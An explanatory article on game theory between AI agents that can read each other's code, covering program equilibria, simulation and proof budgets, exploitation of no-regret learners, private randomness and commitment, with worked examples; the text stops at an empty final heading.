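# Capability asymmetry between AI agents that inspect each other's code

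## What it means for agents to read each other's code, and for one to be stronger

An AI agent is a program that acts for someone, such as by negotiating a price, placing an order or managing an account. Because it is a program, it can give its counterpart a complete description of how it will decide, which no human negotiator can do. Two agents that exchange such descriptions can in principle each check what the other will do, and so make agreements that neither would risk on a promise alone. Game theorists have studied these exchanges since the 1980s, mostly assuming that both sides can use what they receive. Capability asymmetry means that one side can use it far better than the other.

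Suppose a small retailer's purchasing agent consists of a few hundred lines of rules. It opens at $80 a unit, adds $2 each time the seller refuses, and stops at $100, which is all the unit is worth to the retailer. The seller's agent is a large neural network that would accept as little as $85. The two agents exchange their complete code. The seller's agent runs the purchasing rules against a series of refusals, finds that the tenth brings the offer to $100, and refuses ten times. The purchasing agent has the network's several hundred billion weights, but its rules can't extract any information from them, including the $85 minimum. The unit sells for $100, so the seller gets the entire $15 gain from the trade even though both sides disclosed everything.

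### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the program game

Most of the theory starts from the Prisoner's Dilemma, which is simpler than haggling. Two players choose separately, and at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) uses the traditional payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each cell of the payoff table lists the row player's payoff first.

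| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who defects gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Defecting is better either way, so two self-interested players get 1 each, though they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

In a program game, the players submit programs instead of choosing actions. Each program receives the other's source code as input and outputs an action, and the two actions determine the payoffs as before. The rules allow only programs that are sure to halt and output an action. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by changing only its own program. The term comes from Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, who built on John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file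 that other programs can read.

Tennenholtz's example is a one-line program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies of it cooperate and earn 3 each. A player who swaps its copy for any other program meets defection and gets at most 1, so neither player has a reason to swap. Cooperation is therefore stable in a single round, without a court or future dealings to enforce it. However, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, since no replacement earns more than 1 against constant defection.

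The copy-recognising program only has to compare two files, which takes almost no ability but makes it brittle. According to *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), adding a comment to one copy is enough to make the other defect against it. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) observe in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that two groups who had the same idea but wrote their programs separately would have the same problem. Agents of unequal strength are never copies of each other. They could both submit the same short program to act for them, but cooperation would then depend on whether that program is really what will act. Researchers have therefore looked for more flexible conditional cooperators, programs that cooperate only if they establish, by proof or by simulation, that the other program will cooperate.

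Tennenholtz also proved a general theorem, which shows that reading code makes agreement possible but doesn't determine its terms. If the players could reach a set of payoffs by choosing independently, at random if they like, then some program equilibrium yields those payoffs, provided each player gets at least the amount the others could hold it to (1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma). For example, if one player always cooperates and the other cooperates half the time, the first averages 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5 and the second 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 5 = 4. Both figures exceed 1, so this unequal outcome is as stable as the equal one.

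### Three meanings of "more capable"

"Stronger" can refer to computing power, to power of proof, or to skill at understanding code.

An agent with enough computing power can run the other's program and see what it does. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, treat this as a purchase. In their running example, a saver can spend $7,000 on having a programmer test a financial assistant in a sandbox before trusting it with money. A stronger agent, in this sense, is one that can simulate the other for less money. If simulation costs more than the knowledge could earn, nobody simulates and the game stays as it was. *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time* (2009) instead makes the payoffs shrink as a player spends longer computing, and concludes that the computationally stronger player should win the game it studies. Simulation also suits unequal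 pairs better than equal ones. If two programs each begin by running the other, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on forever unless someone designs a way out.

An agent can also use a proof to establish what a program will do without running it. What it can prove depends on its axioms and its proof budget, which is the maximum length of proof it will search for. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, show the effect of the budget with a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. They match it twice with an opponent whose code is fully open to it and consists only of an instruction to defect. With a budget of 10 characters, the program cooperates and earns 0, because no proof is that short. With a budget of a billion characters, it finds the proof, defects and earns 1. Stronger axioms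 settle some general statements that weaker axioms cannot settle with a proof of any length, and they make some other proofs much shorter. If a program is sure to halt, a record of its run amounts to a proof of what it does, so in a single encounter stronger axioms help mainly by making a proof short enough to fit the budget.

Skill at understanding code is the hardest of these to define but the easiest to measure. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models the same two compiled programs and the same 61 analysis tools, and scored each model's account of a program out of seven. On one program, a network service with its own protocol, the models' average scores ranged from 0.0 to 6.8, while the ten best human analysts averaged 6.7. Model size did not explain the spread, since a model with 70 billion parameters scored 0.0 and one with 31 billion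 scored 3.2. Memory did not explain it either, since on average no model's session filled more than about 14% of its context window. The form of the code mattered a good deal. The 31-billion-parameter model's score rose from 3.2 to 6.8 when it received the whole program in one piece, translated back into readable code. Two programs and five runs per model are too few to rank the models finely, but a range that covers nearly the whole scale is probably not due to chance.

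Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested something closer to a program game. They showed twelve models, all now more than a year old, the source code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. When the prompt did not ask for step-by-step reasoning, accuracy on the original code ranged from 40.2% to 87.6%. The top score came from a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering even without such a prompt. The best of the other models reached 81.7%. Strategies that made random choices were harder to classify.

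An agent can have one of these abilities without another. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, though anyone with the hardware can run it. Conversely, a program that counts to 10³⁰ and then defects would take too long for any simulator to run, but a reader can see from its last line that it will defect. One agent may well have more computing power than another but understand less, so an argument that holds for one kind of strength may not hold for another.

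### Who can read whom

Disclosure and reading are separate matters. Once both codes are open, four situations are possible.

| Who can use what it sees | What the exchange amounts to | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | The original game, as if nothing had changed hands | Two networks, each too costly for the other to run or analyse |
| Both | The program game of Tennenholtz | Two short programs |
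| Only the stronger agent | One-way reading | The retailer and the seller |
| Only the weaker agent | The stronger agent is the predictable one | The stronger agent submits a short program; the weaker agent's choice depends on a secret random draw |

A large gap in strength pushes a pair towards the third row. An agent can read another only if it has enough computing steps to work out the other's choice. Suppose the weaker agent spends a million steps on each decision and the stronger agent spends a trillion. The stronger agent can replay the weaker agent's decision a million times while making one of its own, but the weaker agent can follow only a millionth of one decision by the stronger. As the gap widens, reading the weaker agent's code takes a smaller share of the stronger agent's steps, and the weaker agent can follow less of the stronger agent's code. The exception is a stronger agent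 that submits something short or well explained, because the number of steps needed to read it no longer grows with the agent's strength.

The notation of Duclaux and colleagues defines the third row precisely. In their model, a program receives a belief about its opponent, which is a probability for each program the opponent might have submitted. Under full transparency, the belief assigns probability 1 to the program the opponent actually submitted. Under no transparency, the belief is the same whatever the opponent submitted, so the player is in effect back to choosing an action in the original game. In one-way reading, the stronger agent has the first kind of belief and the weaker agent has the second. The weaker agent may have all of the stronger agent's code and still be unable to make its own cooperation depend on that code.

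### Being predicted and being unable to check

Under one-way reading, the stronger agent can predict the weaker agent's moves, but the weaker agent cannot verify the stronger agent's. A useful benchmark for both problems is the security level, the payoff that a player can guarantee itself whatever the other does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting yields 5 or 1, depending on the other player's move, and cooperating yields 3 or 0. Defecting therefore guarantees 1 and cooperating guarantees 0, so the security level is 1. Choosing randomly between the two moves does not raise it.

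In other games, random choice makes a large difference. Kovařík and colleagues describe a guessing game in which both players pick a number, here from 1 to 10. If the numbers match, the hider pays the guesser 1; otherwise the guesser pays the hider 1. Without random choice, the hider's security level is −1, since the guesser might match any fixed number. With random choice, it is 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 1 = 0.8. After disclosure, the hider keeps that 0.8 only if it has private randomness, meaning random draws that its code does not reveal because it makes them later or keeps them secret. Kovařík and colleagues assume a simulator that also foresees the draw, which returns the hider's security level to −1.

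All the harm in the guessing game comes from being predicted. The players' interests are directly opposed, and the hider has no reason to verify any promise. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, being predicted does not hurt the weaker agent, because a stronger agent that seeks the highest payoff would defect whatever it foresaw. The weaker agent's problem is that it cannot tell a program that always defects from one that cooperates exactly when the weaker agent does, and the stronger agent might have submitted either. Let *q* be the probability the weaker agent gives to the cooperative program. Cooperating then earns 3*q* on average, and defecting earns 1 in either case, so the weaker agent should cooperate only if *q* is above one third. If it cannot get that confidence from reading the code, it needs another basis for it. Even legible code may not be enough, since the other party could hand over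 fake code or change the program afterwards, a limitation that Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge in their own approach.

In game theory, the weaker agent under one-way reading is called the leader. It fixes a strategy, and the follower sees that strategy and responds as well as it can. How well the leader does depends on the strategy it fixes. The retailer's agent was a leader when its rules gave away the full $15. If its code had instead contained a single offer of $86 and no way to raise it, the seller's agent would have gained 86 − 85 = $1 by accepting and nothing by refusing, and the retailer would have kept 100 − 86 = $14. Kovařík and colleagues find games in which simulation helps only the simulator, only the simulated player, or both, and others in which it hurts both.

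There are four views on how reading each other's code affects agents of unequal capability. The first is that it benefits the stronger agent, which learns the weaker agent's limits and reveals nothing the weaker agent can use. The second is that being read can help the weaker agent, because the stronger agent has to take into account a commitment it can see. The third, more pessimistic view is that the weaker agent cannot take part in agreements at all, because cooperation between agents that read each other's code depends on verifying promises, which the weaker agent cannot do. The fourth is that the stronger agent can make itself checkable, either by submitting a program simple enough for the weaker agent to follow or by supplying a proof that the weaker agent can verify but could never have found.

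## The view that disclosure benefits the stronger agent

Under one-way reading, the weaker agent learns nothing from the exchange, so it can gain only if being read makes the stronger agent treat it better. This cannot happen when the two agents' interests are directly opposed. Suppose the weaker agent would run the same program whether or not it disclosed the code. Reading the code never lowers the best payoff the stronger agent can get, because the stronger agent can always ignore it and act as it would have otherwise. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the weaker agent loses whatever the stronger agent gains by reading. The weaker agent therefore loses nothing by refusing to disclose, and may lose a great deal by agreeing.

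### Matching pennies

Matching pennies is the guessing game from the previous section with two options, heads and tails, instead of ten. The guesser again wins 1 from the hider if their choices match and loses 1 otherwise. Suppose the hider's program plays a fixed list of 1,000 choices that its designer generated by tossing a coin. While the list is secret, the guesser can expect to do no better than chance, and the hider averages 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0 per round. After disclosure, the guesser runs the program before each round and wins all 1,000. Any other deterministic program, however intricate, does just as badly against a guesser that can run it, because it has only one possible next move.

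Secrecy protects a program less than this comparison suggests, because a capable opponent may be able to work out the program from its play. *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players* (Fortnow and Whang, 1994) extended earlier work by Gilboa and Samet on games that repeat forever. The stronger player in its model never sees the other's code and knows only what kind of machine it faces, such as a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. For matching pennies, the paper gives an efficient strategy that learns enough about any finite automaton to win every round from some point on. The number of rounds needed to reach that point grows only as a power of the number of states.

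They also considered weaker players that can run any polynomial-time program, whose computing time before each move is at most some power of the round number. A stronger player without that limit still wins eventually. It works through a list of all such programs, assuming that its opponent is running the first and moving to the next each time it loses a round. Once it reaches the right program, it never loses again, but the list is so long that this could take an enormous number of rounds.

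The Prisoner's Dilemma is much harder for the stronger player than matching pennies, because the weaker player can reward or punish it. One of Fortnow and Whang's automata defects until its opponent has played a particular sequence of moves, then cooperates for as long as the opponent defects. A player who knows the sequence can then get the game's highest payoff every round. A player who has to search for it may need 2ⁿ⁻¹ rounds if the automaton has *n* states, which is over a billion rounds for 31 states. Disclosure reveals the sequence at once, so the stronger agent gains far more from seeing the code here than in matching pennies.

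However, the same paper contains a program that would limit the payoff of any computable opponent even after disclosure. It checks the opponent's past moves against every possible program in turn and defects for a long stretch whenever one fits. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, every computable strategy, including those with the program's full code built in, earns at most 2.5 per round against it in the long run, although an uncomputable strategy would earn 4.

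### A revealed reservation price

Both sides gain from a sale, so bargaining is not zero-sum, but their interests are opposed over the price. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) defines a reservation price as the most a buyer will pay or the least a seller will accept. If the buyer's reservation price is *b*, the seller's is *s*, and they agree on a price *p*, the buyer gets (*b* − *p*)/(*b* − *s*) of the gain and the seller gets the rest.

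In the earlier example, the retailer's limit is $100 and the seller's minimum is $85. If the seller names a single price and, without the retailer's code, treats every limit from $85 to $105 as equally likely, a price of *p* sells with probability (105 − *p*)/20. The seller then earns (*p* − 85)(105 − *p*)/20 on average, which is highest at *p* = 95. The retailer buys at $95 and keeps $5, a third of the $15 gain. If the retailer's code reveals the limit, the seller asks for $100 and the retailer again keeps nothing.

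A retailer with a limit of $90 would have missed out on the sealed deal. With disclosure it gets a deal, but at $90, so it gains nothing either. Averaged over all the limits the seller thinks possible, disclosure raises the total gain from $7.50 to $10. The seller's share rises from $5 to $10, and the retailer's falls from $2.50 to zero.

Cryptocurrency traders face a version of this problem in practice. On Uniswap V2, an exchange run by software, each purchase of a token raises its price, so traders set a slippage tolerance, the most they will let the price worsen. A trader who accepts 2% on a token quoted at $100 in effect reveals a limit of about $102, because the order is publicly visible before it goes through. In a sandwich attack, someone buys the token first, lets the trader's order go through at the higher price, and then sells. According to *The Walls Have Ears* (2025), the attacker's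 most profitable first purchase is the one that pushes the trader exactly to the limit. *Price manipulation schemes of new crypto-tokens in decentralized exchanges* (2025) adds that the attacker's profit peaks before the limit if the tolerance is very generous, and that the price moves too little for the attack to be profitable if the exchange holds a large stock of the token.

Hiding the order does not always solve the problem. *How Much Must a Private Mempool Hide?* (2026) considers attackers who know only that an order is above some minimum size. If that minimum is high enough, an attack designed to work on every order above it remains profitable.

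### Exploiting a known learning rule

Many agents adjust their play to what has worked, so their code reveals a learning rule rather than a fixed strategy. An opponent that knows the rule can steer the agent.

Researchers usually judge such rules by their regret. A learner's regret is the total payoff it would have earned by playing its best single action in every round, minus the total it actually earned. A no-regret algorithm's average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows, whatever the opponent does. Many standard algorithms, such as multiplicative weights and EXP3, are also mean-based, meaning they almost never choose an action whose total payoff so far is well behind another's.

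Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, worked out how much a seller can take from a mean-based buyer. In their example, the seller offers one item per round, which is randomly worth 1/4 to the buyer in half of the rounds, 1/2 in a quarter and 1 in the remaining quarter. The buyer keeps a separate record of what has worked at each value. With a fixed price, the seller can earn at most 1/4 per round, or 300 over 1,200 rounds. Suppose the seller instead accepts only bids of 0, which buy nothing, and bids of 1, which always get the item. A bid of 1 is free for the first 600 rounds and costs 1 afterwards.

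By round 600, the buyer has gained 1/2 each time it bid 1 at a value of 1/2. It then loses 1/2 each time, so its total gain at that value doesn't fall to zero until the last round. At a value of 1/4, it has gained 1/4 each time and then loses 3/4 each time, so its total gain at that value falls to zero at round 800. The seller therefore sells at a price of 1 in each of rounds 601 to 800 and in about half of the 400 rounds after that, earning 200 + 200 = 400. The buyer has no regret at either value, because it ends up with zero, the same as if it had never bought.

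With a more elaborate schedule of bids, the seller can take almost all of the 600 that the items are worth to the buyer in this example. A buyer that never bids above its value is better protected, but the seller can still get 350 from it.

The seller can do this without seeing the buyer's code. It only has to know that the buyer's rule is mean-based, and the schedule that takes nearly everything doesn't depend on how often each value comes up. Braverman and colleagues cite evidence that most advertisers' bids on Bing were consistent with no-regret learning, so a seller might guess that the rule is mean-based. Disclosure removes the need to guess, but a buyer that runs a standard algorithm may not be much safer if it keeps its code private.

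*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) extended the analysis from sales to two-player games in general. It compares the stronger agent's earnings with the leader's payoff, the most a player can get as leader. The stronger agent can lead even if its code is unreadable, because the learner responds to how it has played. Under a mild condition on the game, the stronger agent can average very nearly the leader's payoff against any no-regret learner. It does this by playing the leader's strategy, adjusted slightly so that the reply it wants is strictly the learner's best. A learner that kept choosing anything else would build up regret.

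The stronger agent can sometimes do better than that against a mean-based learner. In the following game, adapted from Deng and colleagues, the stronger agent chooses the row, and its payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The stronger agent's payoff as leader is 0. If it fixes a strategy that plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Middle, and the stronger agent loses 2. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, no column gives it more than 0 on average.

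Now suppose the stronger agent plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. During the first half, the learner settles on Left, and the stronger agent gets 0. By round 500, Left would have given the learner a total of 5, Right 0 and Middle −500. After the switch to Bottom, Left loses 1 per round and falls behind Right after about five rounds. Middle gains 1 per round, but its total takes the whole second half to return to zero. The learner therefore plays Right for about 495 rounds, which gives the stronger agent 2 per round and about 990 in total, although the leader's payoff is 0.

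The learner's own total is about 0, the same as it would have earned by playing only Right or only Middle, so it has practically no regret. But it would have earned 495 more if it had played Middle each time it played Right. Swap regret measures this kind of loss as the most the learner could have gained by replacing every occurrence of each action with some other action.

Deng and colleagues proved that no agent can average more than the leader's payoff against a learner whose swap regret per round shrinks to zero. If the rounds are grouped by the learner's action, the stronger agent's moves within each group average out to some mixture. The learner's action must be nearly a best reply to that mixture, since otherwise the learner would have gained by swapping it for another action. The stronger agent therefore earns about what it would have earned by committing openly to that mixture, which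 is never more than the leader's payoff. The same limit applies against any no-regret learner in zero-sum games, and against any no-regret learner with only two actions, because with two actions having no regret implies having no swap regret.

Braverman and colleagues built a similar safeguard for buyers. Their improved rule also compares the buyer's results with what it would have earned by acting as it does when it values the item less. In the example, a buyer with a value of 1/2 would notice that it would have done better to stop at round 800, as it did when its value was 1/4. Against this rule, the seller can earn little more than the 300 it would get from a fixed price. A weaker agent that chooses its learning rule carefully can therefore disclose the rule and still limit what the other side can take.

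The stronger agent may not find the best way to exploit the weaker agent's learning rule, even after reading it. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* that, unless P = NP, finding a nearly optimal plan against a known mean-based learner is computationally intractable in some games that are not zero-sum. But the stronger agent may not need the best plan, since giving items away and then overcharging for them takes no difficult computation.

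### Private randomness as a defence

In matching pennies, the weaker agent can protect itself by playing at random. Suppose the hider discloses a program that tosses a fair coin each round and plays the result. The guesser understands this program completely but still wins only half the time, so the hider averages 0, as it did with a sealed list. The harm from disclosure therefore came from the hider's predictability. In every zero-sum game, some random mixture of moves similarly guarantees a player its security level with random choice, even if the opponent knows the mixture. The weaker agent can publish that mixture to an opponent of any strength. Publishing the coin-toss program is even safer than keeping a pattern sealed, because the opponent might learn the pattern from play.

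As in the guessing game, the defence depends on private randomness, and it is easy to make the random draw too early. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, describe a robot that plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. A reader who learns only these probabilities gains no advantage. If the robot's owner instead picks at random among three robots that each play only one move, and submits that robot, the reader wins every time because the draw took place before the code was read.

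The program also needs enough randomness for the whole game. In *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, Budinich and Fortnow (2011) proved that if a player has fewer than (1 − *γ*)*n* coin tosses for *n* rounds, a reader with unlimited computing power can win an average of at least *γ* per round. The reader lists every sequence of moves that the tosses could produce, plays against the move that most of them predict, and crosses off the sequences that turn out to be wrong. With 600 tosses for 1,000 rounds, the player loses at least 0.4 per round on average.

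No real computer could list 2⁶⁰⁰ sequences, so a program can usually manage with a short random seed that a pseudorandom generator stretches into a long series of random-looking numbers. Budinich and Fortnow showed that this works against readers limited to polynomial time if and only if one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography also assumes that they exist. Hubáček, Naor and Ullman (2015), in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?*, extended the negative half of the result from matching pennies to repeated zero-sum games in general. If one-way functions do not exist, an efficient reader can reconstruct enough of a small seed to gain an advantage.

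The weaker agent can therefore use the defence without matching the stronger one's computing power, but it needs a seed too long to guess. Budinich and Fortnow also describe a method that needs a far shorter seed. That method relies on the randomising player having more computing time than the player reading its code, and the weaker agent has less.

### When a private coin does not help

The defence fails if the stronger agent obtains the seed. A pseudorandom generator's output follows entirely from its seed, so a program disclosed with the seed written into it is deterministic and loses every round. A guessable seed is almost as bad. A seed of 20 random bits has about a million possible values, and each round of matching pennies typically eliminates about half of those that remain. The guesser therefore knows the seed after roughly 20 rounds, and the hider can expect to lose at least 980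 rounds out of 1,000.

Choosing actions at random doesn't protect a learner whose rule the opponent can steer. Multiplicative weights and EXP3 already randomize, and the seller in the example above didn't need to predict any draw because it controlled the payoff records that set the probabilities. In zero-sum games, the no-regret guarantee keeps the damage small, but randomness doesn't eliminate it. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, studied whether adding random errors to a learner's payoff record would protect it. With a common learning rate and under certain conditions on the game and the errors, an opponent that knows the rule can still gain an amount that grows with the square root of the number of rounds. Over a million rounds, that is on the order of 1,000, or about 0.001 per round.

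Some games, such as a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, do not reward randomising. In other games, randomising privately can prevent a deal that would have helped both sides. Kovařík and colleagues describe an investor, Alice, who can lend $100,000 to Bob's robot. If the robot cooperates, each side makes $20,000; if it defects, it keeps her money. Alice can pay $2,000 to read the robot before deciding. If reading reveals the robot's actual move, there is an equilibrium in which both sides gain on average.

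If reading reveals only probabilities, Bob is tempted to submit a robot that cooperates just often enough for lending to be worthwhile, which is five times in six because 5/6 × $20,000 equals 1/6 × $100,000. Alice then makes nothing on average by lending and cannot recover the cost of reading, so she refuses the deal and Bob gets nothing. The deal can survive if Alice also has the option of lending on safer terms, because the robot must then cooperate more often to win her full trust. A private coin, whose outcome Alice cannot predict, can also make a deal possible. For example, if Bob has to protect his profits with a randomly generated password, he would not deal with Alice if she could predict it.

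Randomness cannot hide a reservation price either. The retailer's agent could vary its opening offers at random, but if it always accepts $100 in the end, the seller only has to hold out for $100. The agent does better if it sometimes turns down a high price. Suppose it always accepts prices up to $90 and accepts higher prices, up to $100, with probability 1/4. The seller is sure to make $5 by asking for $90, but would make an average of 1/4 × $15 = $3.75 by asking for $100. It asks for $90, and the retailer keeps $10. An agent that never paid more than $90 would do just as well without randomness, because the seller can read in its code that it will refuse a higher price. The same kind of refusal protects the earlier agent that makes a single offer of $86.

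## The view that being read can help the weaker agent

A weaker agent that expects a stronger one to read its code can choose its program accordingly. The argument against disclosure assumed that the weaker agent would run the same program whether or not anyone read it. If it expects to be read, it can choose a program that makes a fixed demand, so that the stronger agent must either meet the demand or lose the deal. The stronger agent does best to accept if the deal is still worth something to it on those terms.

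### The demand game

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, illustrate this with a game they credit to Vladimir Slepnev. A human and a computer agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives its own number in dollars. Otherwise, neither receives anything. The agent can simulate the human completely, while the human knows only that the agent is a very powerful predictor. The human writes 9, expecting the agent to foresee this and adapt. The agent foresees the 9 and writes 1, because any higher number would leave both players with nothing.

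If neither player could predict the other, any two numbers that add up to 10 would be an equilibrium. A player who raised its number would lose everything, and a player who lowered it would receive less. The rules don't favour 9 and 1 over 5 and 5 or 1 and 9. Once the agent can predict the human, the human in effect chooses among these equilibria. Demanding 10 would be a mistake, because the agent would get nothing whatever it wrote and so would have no reason to write 0.

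The human is the leader in this game, and the agent is the follower. Leading often helps because the leader can commit to its move from any equilibrium in which neither player chooses at random. If the follower has only one best reply to that move, it will make the same move as in the equilibrium. The leader therefore gets at least as much as in its favourite equilibrium of this kind. The argument does not apply to matching pennies, which has no equilibrium without random choice.

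Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that an agent should lose because it predicts better. But to succeed, the human has to know that the agent will predict the demand and give in to it, and one-way reading does not supply that information. Suppose the human thinks the agent will do this with probability *p* and will otherwise write 5. A demand of 5 earns 5 in either case, and a demand of 9 earns 9*p* on average, so demanding 9 is worthwhile only if *p* is above 5/9, or about 56%.

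The human also has to know how much they can demand. The retailer's fixed offer of $86 worked only because it was just above the seller's minimum, which the retailer could not extract from the seller's code. Suppose the retailer thinks every minimum from $80 to $100 is equally likely. A fixed offer of *p* dollars then succeeds with probability (*p* − 80)/20 and earns the retailer 100 − *p* dollars if it succeeds. The best offer is $90, which earns $10 half the time, or $5 on average. That is less than a well-informed leader would get, but more than the zero the retailer earned with its original code.

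### Blackmail by a simple machine

A machine with almost no ability can make such demands in a repeated game. *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality* (Gilboa and Samet, 1989) studies a repeated game between a player with unlimited reasoning power and a player restricted to connected finite automata, which can get from any internal state to any other. This restriction rules out what Fortnow and Whang call vengeful strategies, which may punish an opponent forever for a move it made in the first few rounds, before it could have known to avoid that move. Against a connected automaton, the unlimited player can experiment without lasting harm, learn which automaton it faces and then play the best reply.

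Gilboa and Samet proved that the unlimited player has a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best against every automaton the weaker player might choose. The weaker player therefore knows that its opponent will end up playing the best reply to any automaton, so it can pick the automaton whose best reply is best for the weaker player. Gilboa and Samet call this blackmail and show that it works in some games.

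The following automaton does it in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. It starts in state 1.

| State | Automaton's move | If the opponent cooperates | If the opponent defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defect | Go to state 2 | Stay |
| 2 | Cooperate | Go to state 1 | Go to state 3 |
| 3 | Defect | Go to state 4 | Stay |
| 4 | Defect | Go to state 1 | Stay |

An opponent that always cooperates gets 0 and 3 in alternate rounds, averaging 1.5, while the automaton gets 5 and 3, averaging 4. An opponent that always defects gets only 1. An opponent that defects only when the automaton cooperates earns 5 in that round, but must then cooperate for three rounds, earning nothing, before the automaton cooperates again, so it averages 5/4 = 1.25. Always cooperating is therefore the best reply, and unlimited reasoning power only helps the opponent find it.

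A greedier automaton could cooperate in only slightly more than a third of the rounds. The opponent would average just over 1, barely more than it would get by always defecting, and the automaton would average almost 4.33.

The unlimited player in this model has to learn how the automaton behaves by playing against it. A blackmailer would therefore rather disclose its code, so that the opponent complies from the start. Disclosure would also make it practical to use a program that punishes forever after one defection. Such a program is dangerous to both sides if the opponent might trigger it by accident, but an opponent that has read the code knows which move to avoid.

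Gilboa and Samet proved the opposite for zero-sum games. In the long run, the unlimited player can push any finite automaton, connected or not, down to the payoff that the automaton could guarantee itself without randomizing. Fortnow and Whang's analysis of two-move games suggests that the weaker player has leverage only if its move changes the best payoff its opponent could get. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that payoff is 5 or 1, but in matching pennies it is always 1.

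### Being simulated and being trusted

A readable program can also make an agent trustworthy. Kovařík and colleagues work through the example of Alice, a saver who can test a financial assistant before trusting it. Alice has $100,000. If she hires an assistant from a company called Bobble and it cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which she and Bobble split equally. If it defects, Bobble takes the whole $150,000. Without a test, Alice will hire the assistant only if the chance of defection is at most 20%, the point at which her expected gain (0.8 × $25,000) equals her expected loss (0.2 × $100,000). But if she were sure to hire it, Bobble would do best to have it defect. She therefore keeps her money in the bank, and neither side gains anything.

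Now suppose that Bobble shares the assistant's code, and Alice can pay $7,000 for the test. The assistant cannot tell the test from the real thing, or at least cannot react to the difference. In one equilibrium, Alice runs the test five times in six and otherwise trusts the assistant without testing it, while Bobble supplies an assistant that defects 7% of the time. Bobble has no reason to change, because a defecting assistant goes untested one time in six and then takes $150,000, for an average of $25,000, the same as cooperating. Alice has no reason to change either, because skipping the test would lose her an average of 7% of $100,000, which is exactly what the test costs. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000.

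The same calculation applies as the reader becomes more capable and simulation becomes cheaper. If the test costs *c* thousand dollars, the assistant defects with probability *c*/100, Alice gains 25 − 1.25*c* thousand on average, and Bobble gains 25 thousand whatever the cost. A cheaper test therefore benefits Alice and leaves Bobble's gain unchanged. Above $20,000, the test is too expensive to support a deal.

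An agent that needs to be trusted may therefore want to make reading cheaper. Kovařík and colleagues note in their later paper that the agent could do this by making itself easier to understand or by subsidising the simulation. For example, if the test cost $30,000, Bobble could pay $11,000 of it in advance, leaving Alice to pay $19,000. Bobble would still be $14,000 better off on average than without a deal.

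The earlier paper extends the result to games in which both players would do better than in any ordinary equilibrium if the simulated player could fix its best non-random move in advance. If simulation is cheap enough, and subject to a condition on ties, such a game has an equilibrium that is better for both players than any without simulation. However, the players may not reach it. If Alice is sure that Bobble's assistant will defect, she has no reason to pay for a test, and if she never tests or hires, Bobble has no reason to make the assistant cooperate.

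### Where simulation does harm

In some games, simulation harms the player who does the simulating. In this example from Kovařík and colleagues, the simulating player chooses the row, and its payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the column player chooses Left, which is better for it whatever the reader does. The reader replies with Down and gets 2, while the column player gets 1. But if the reader is going to simulate, the column player can switch to Right. The reader's best reply is then Up, which gives the reader 1 and the column player 2.

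This second outcome is an equilibrium even if simulation is free and the reader can decline to use it. The original outcome is still an equilibrium too, but a fragile one, because any chance that the column player will choose Right makes simulating more attractive than playing Down. If someone paid the reader to simulate, the original outcome would no longer be an equilibrium. The ability to read can therefore harm its owner simply because the other player expects the owner to use it.

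Simulation can also harm both players by exposing something the weaker agent needs to keep secret, such as the password mentioned earlier. In the paper's example, two partners can start a business that earns each of them 100, and the second protects its share with a random four-letter password. There are 456,976 possible passwords and a wrong guess costs 999, so the first partner doesn't try to steal the money. If simulation cost little, the first partner could learn the password, steal the money and get 200. The second partner would therefore refuse to start the business, and both would miss out on the 100. The first partner would be better off unable to read the password, but it can't credibly promise not to read it.

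### When more computing power seems to hurt

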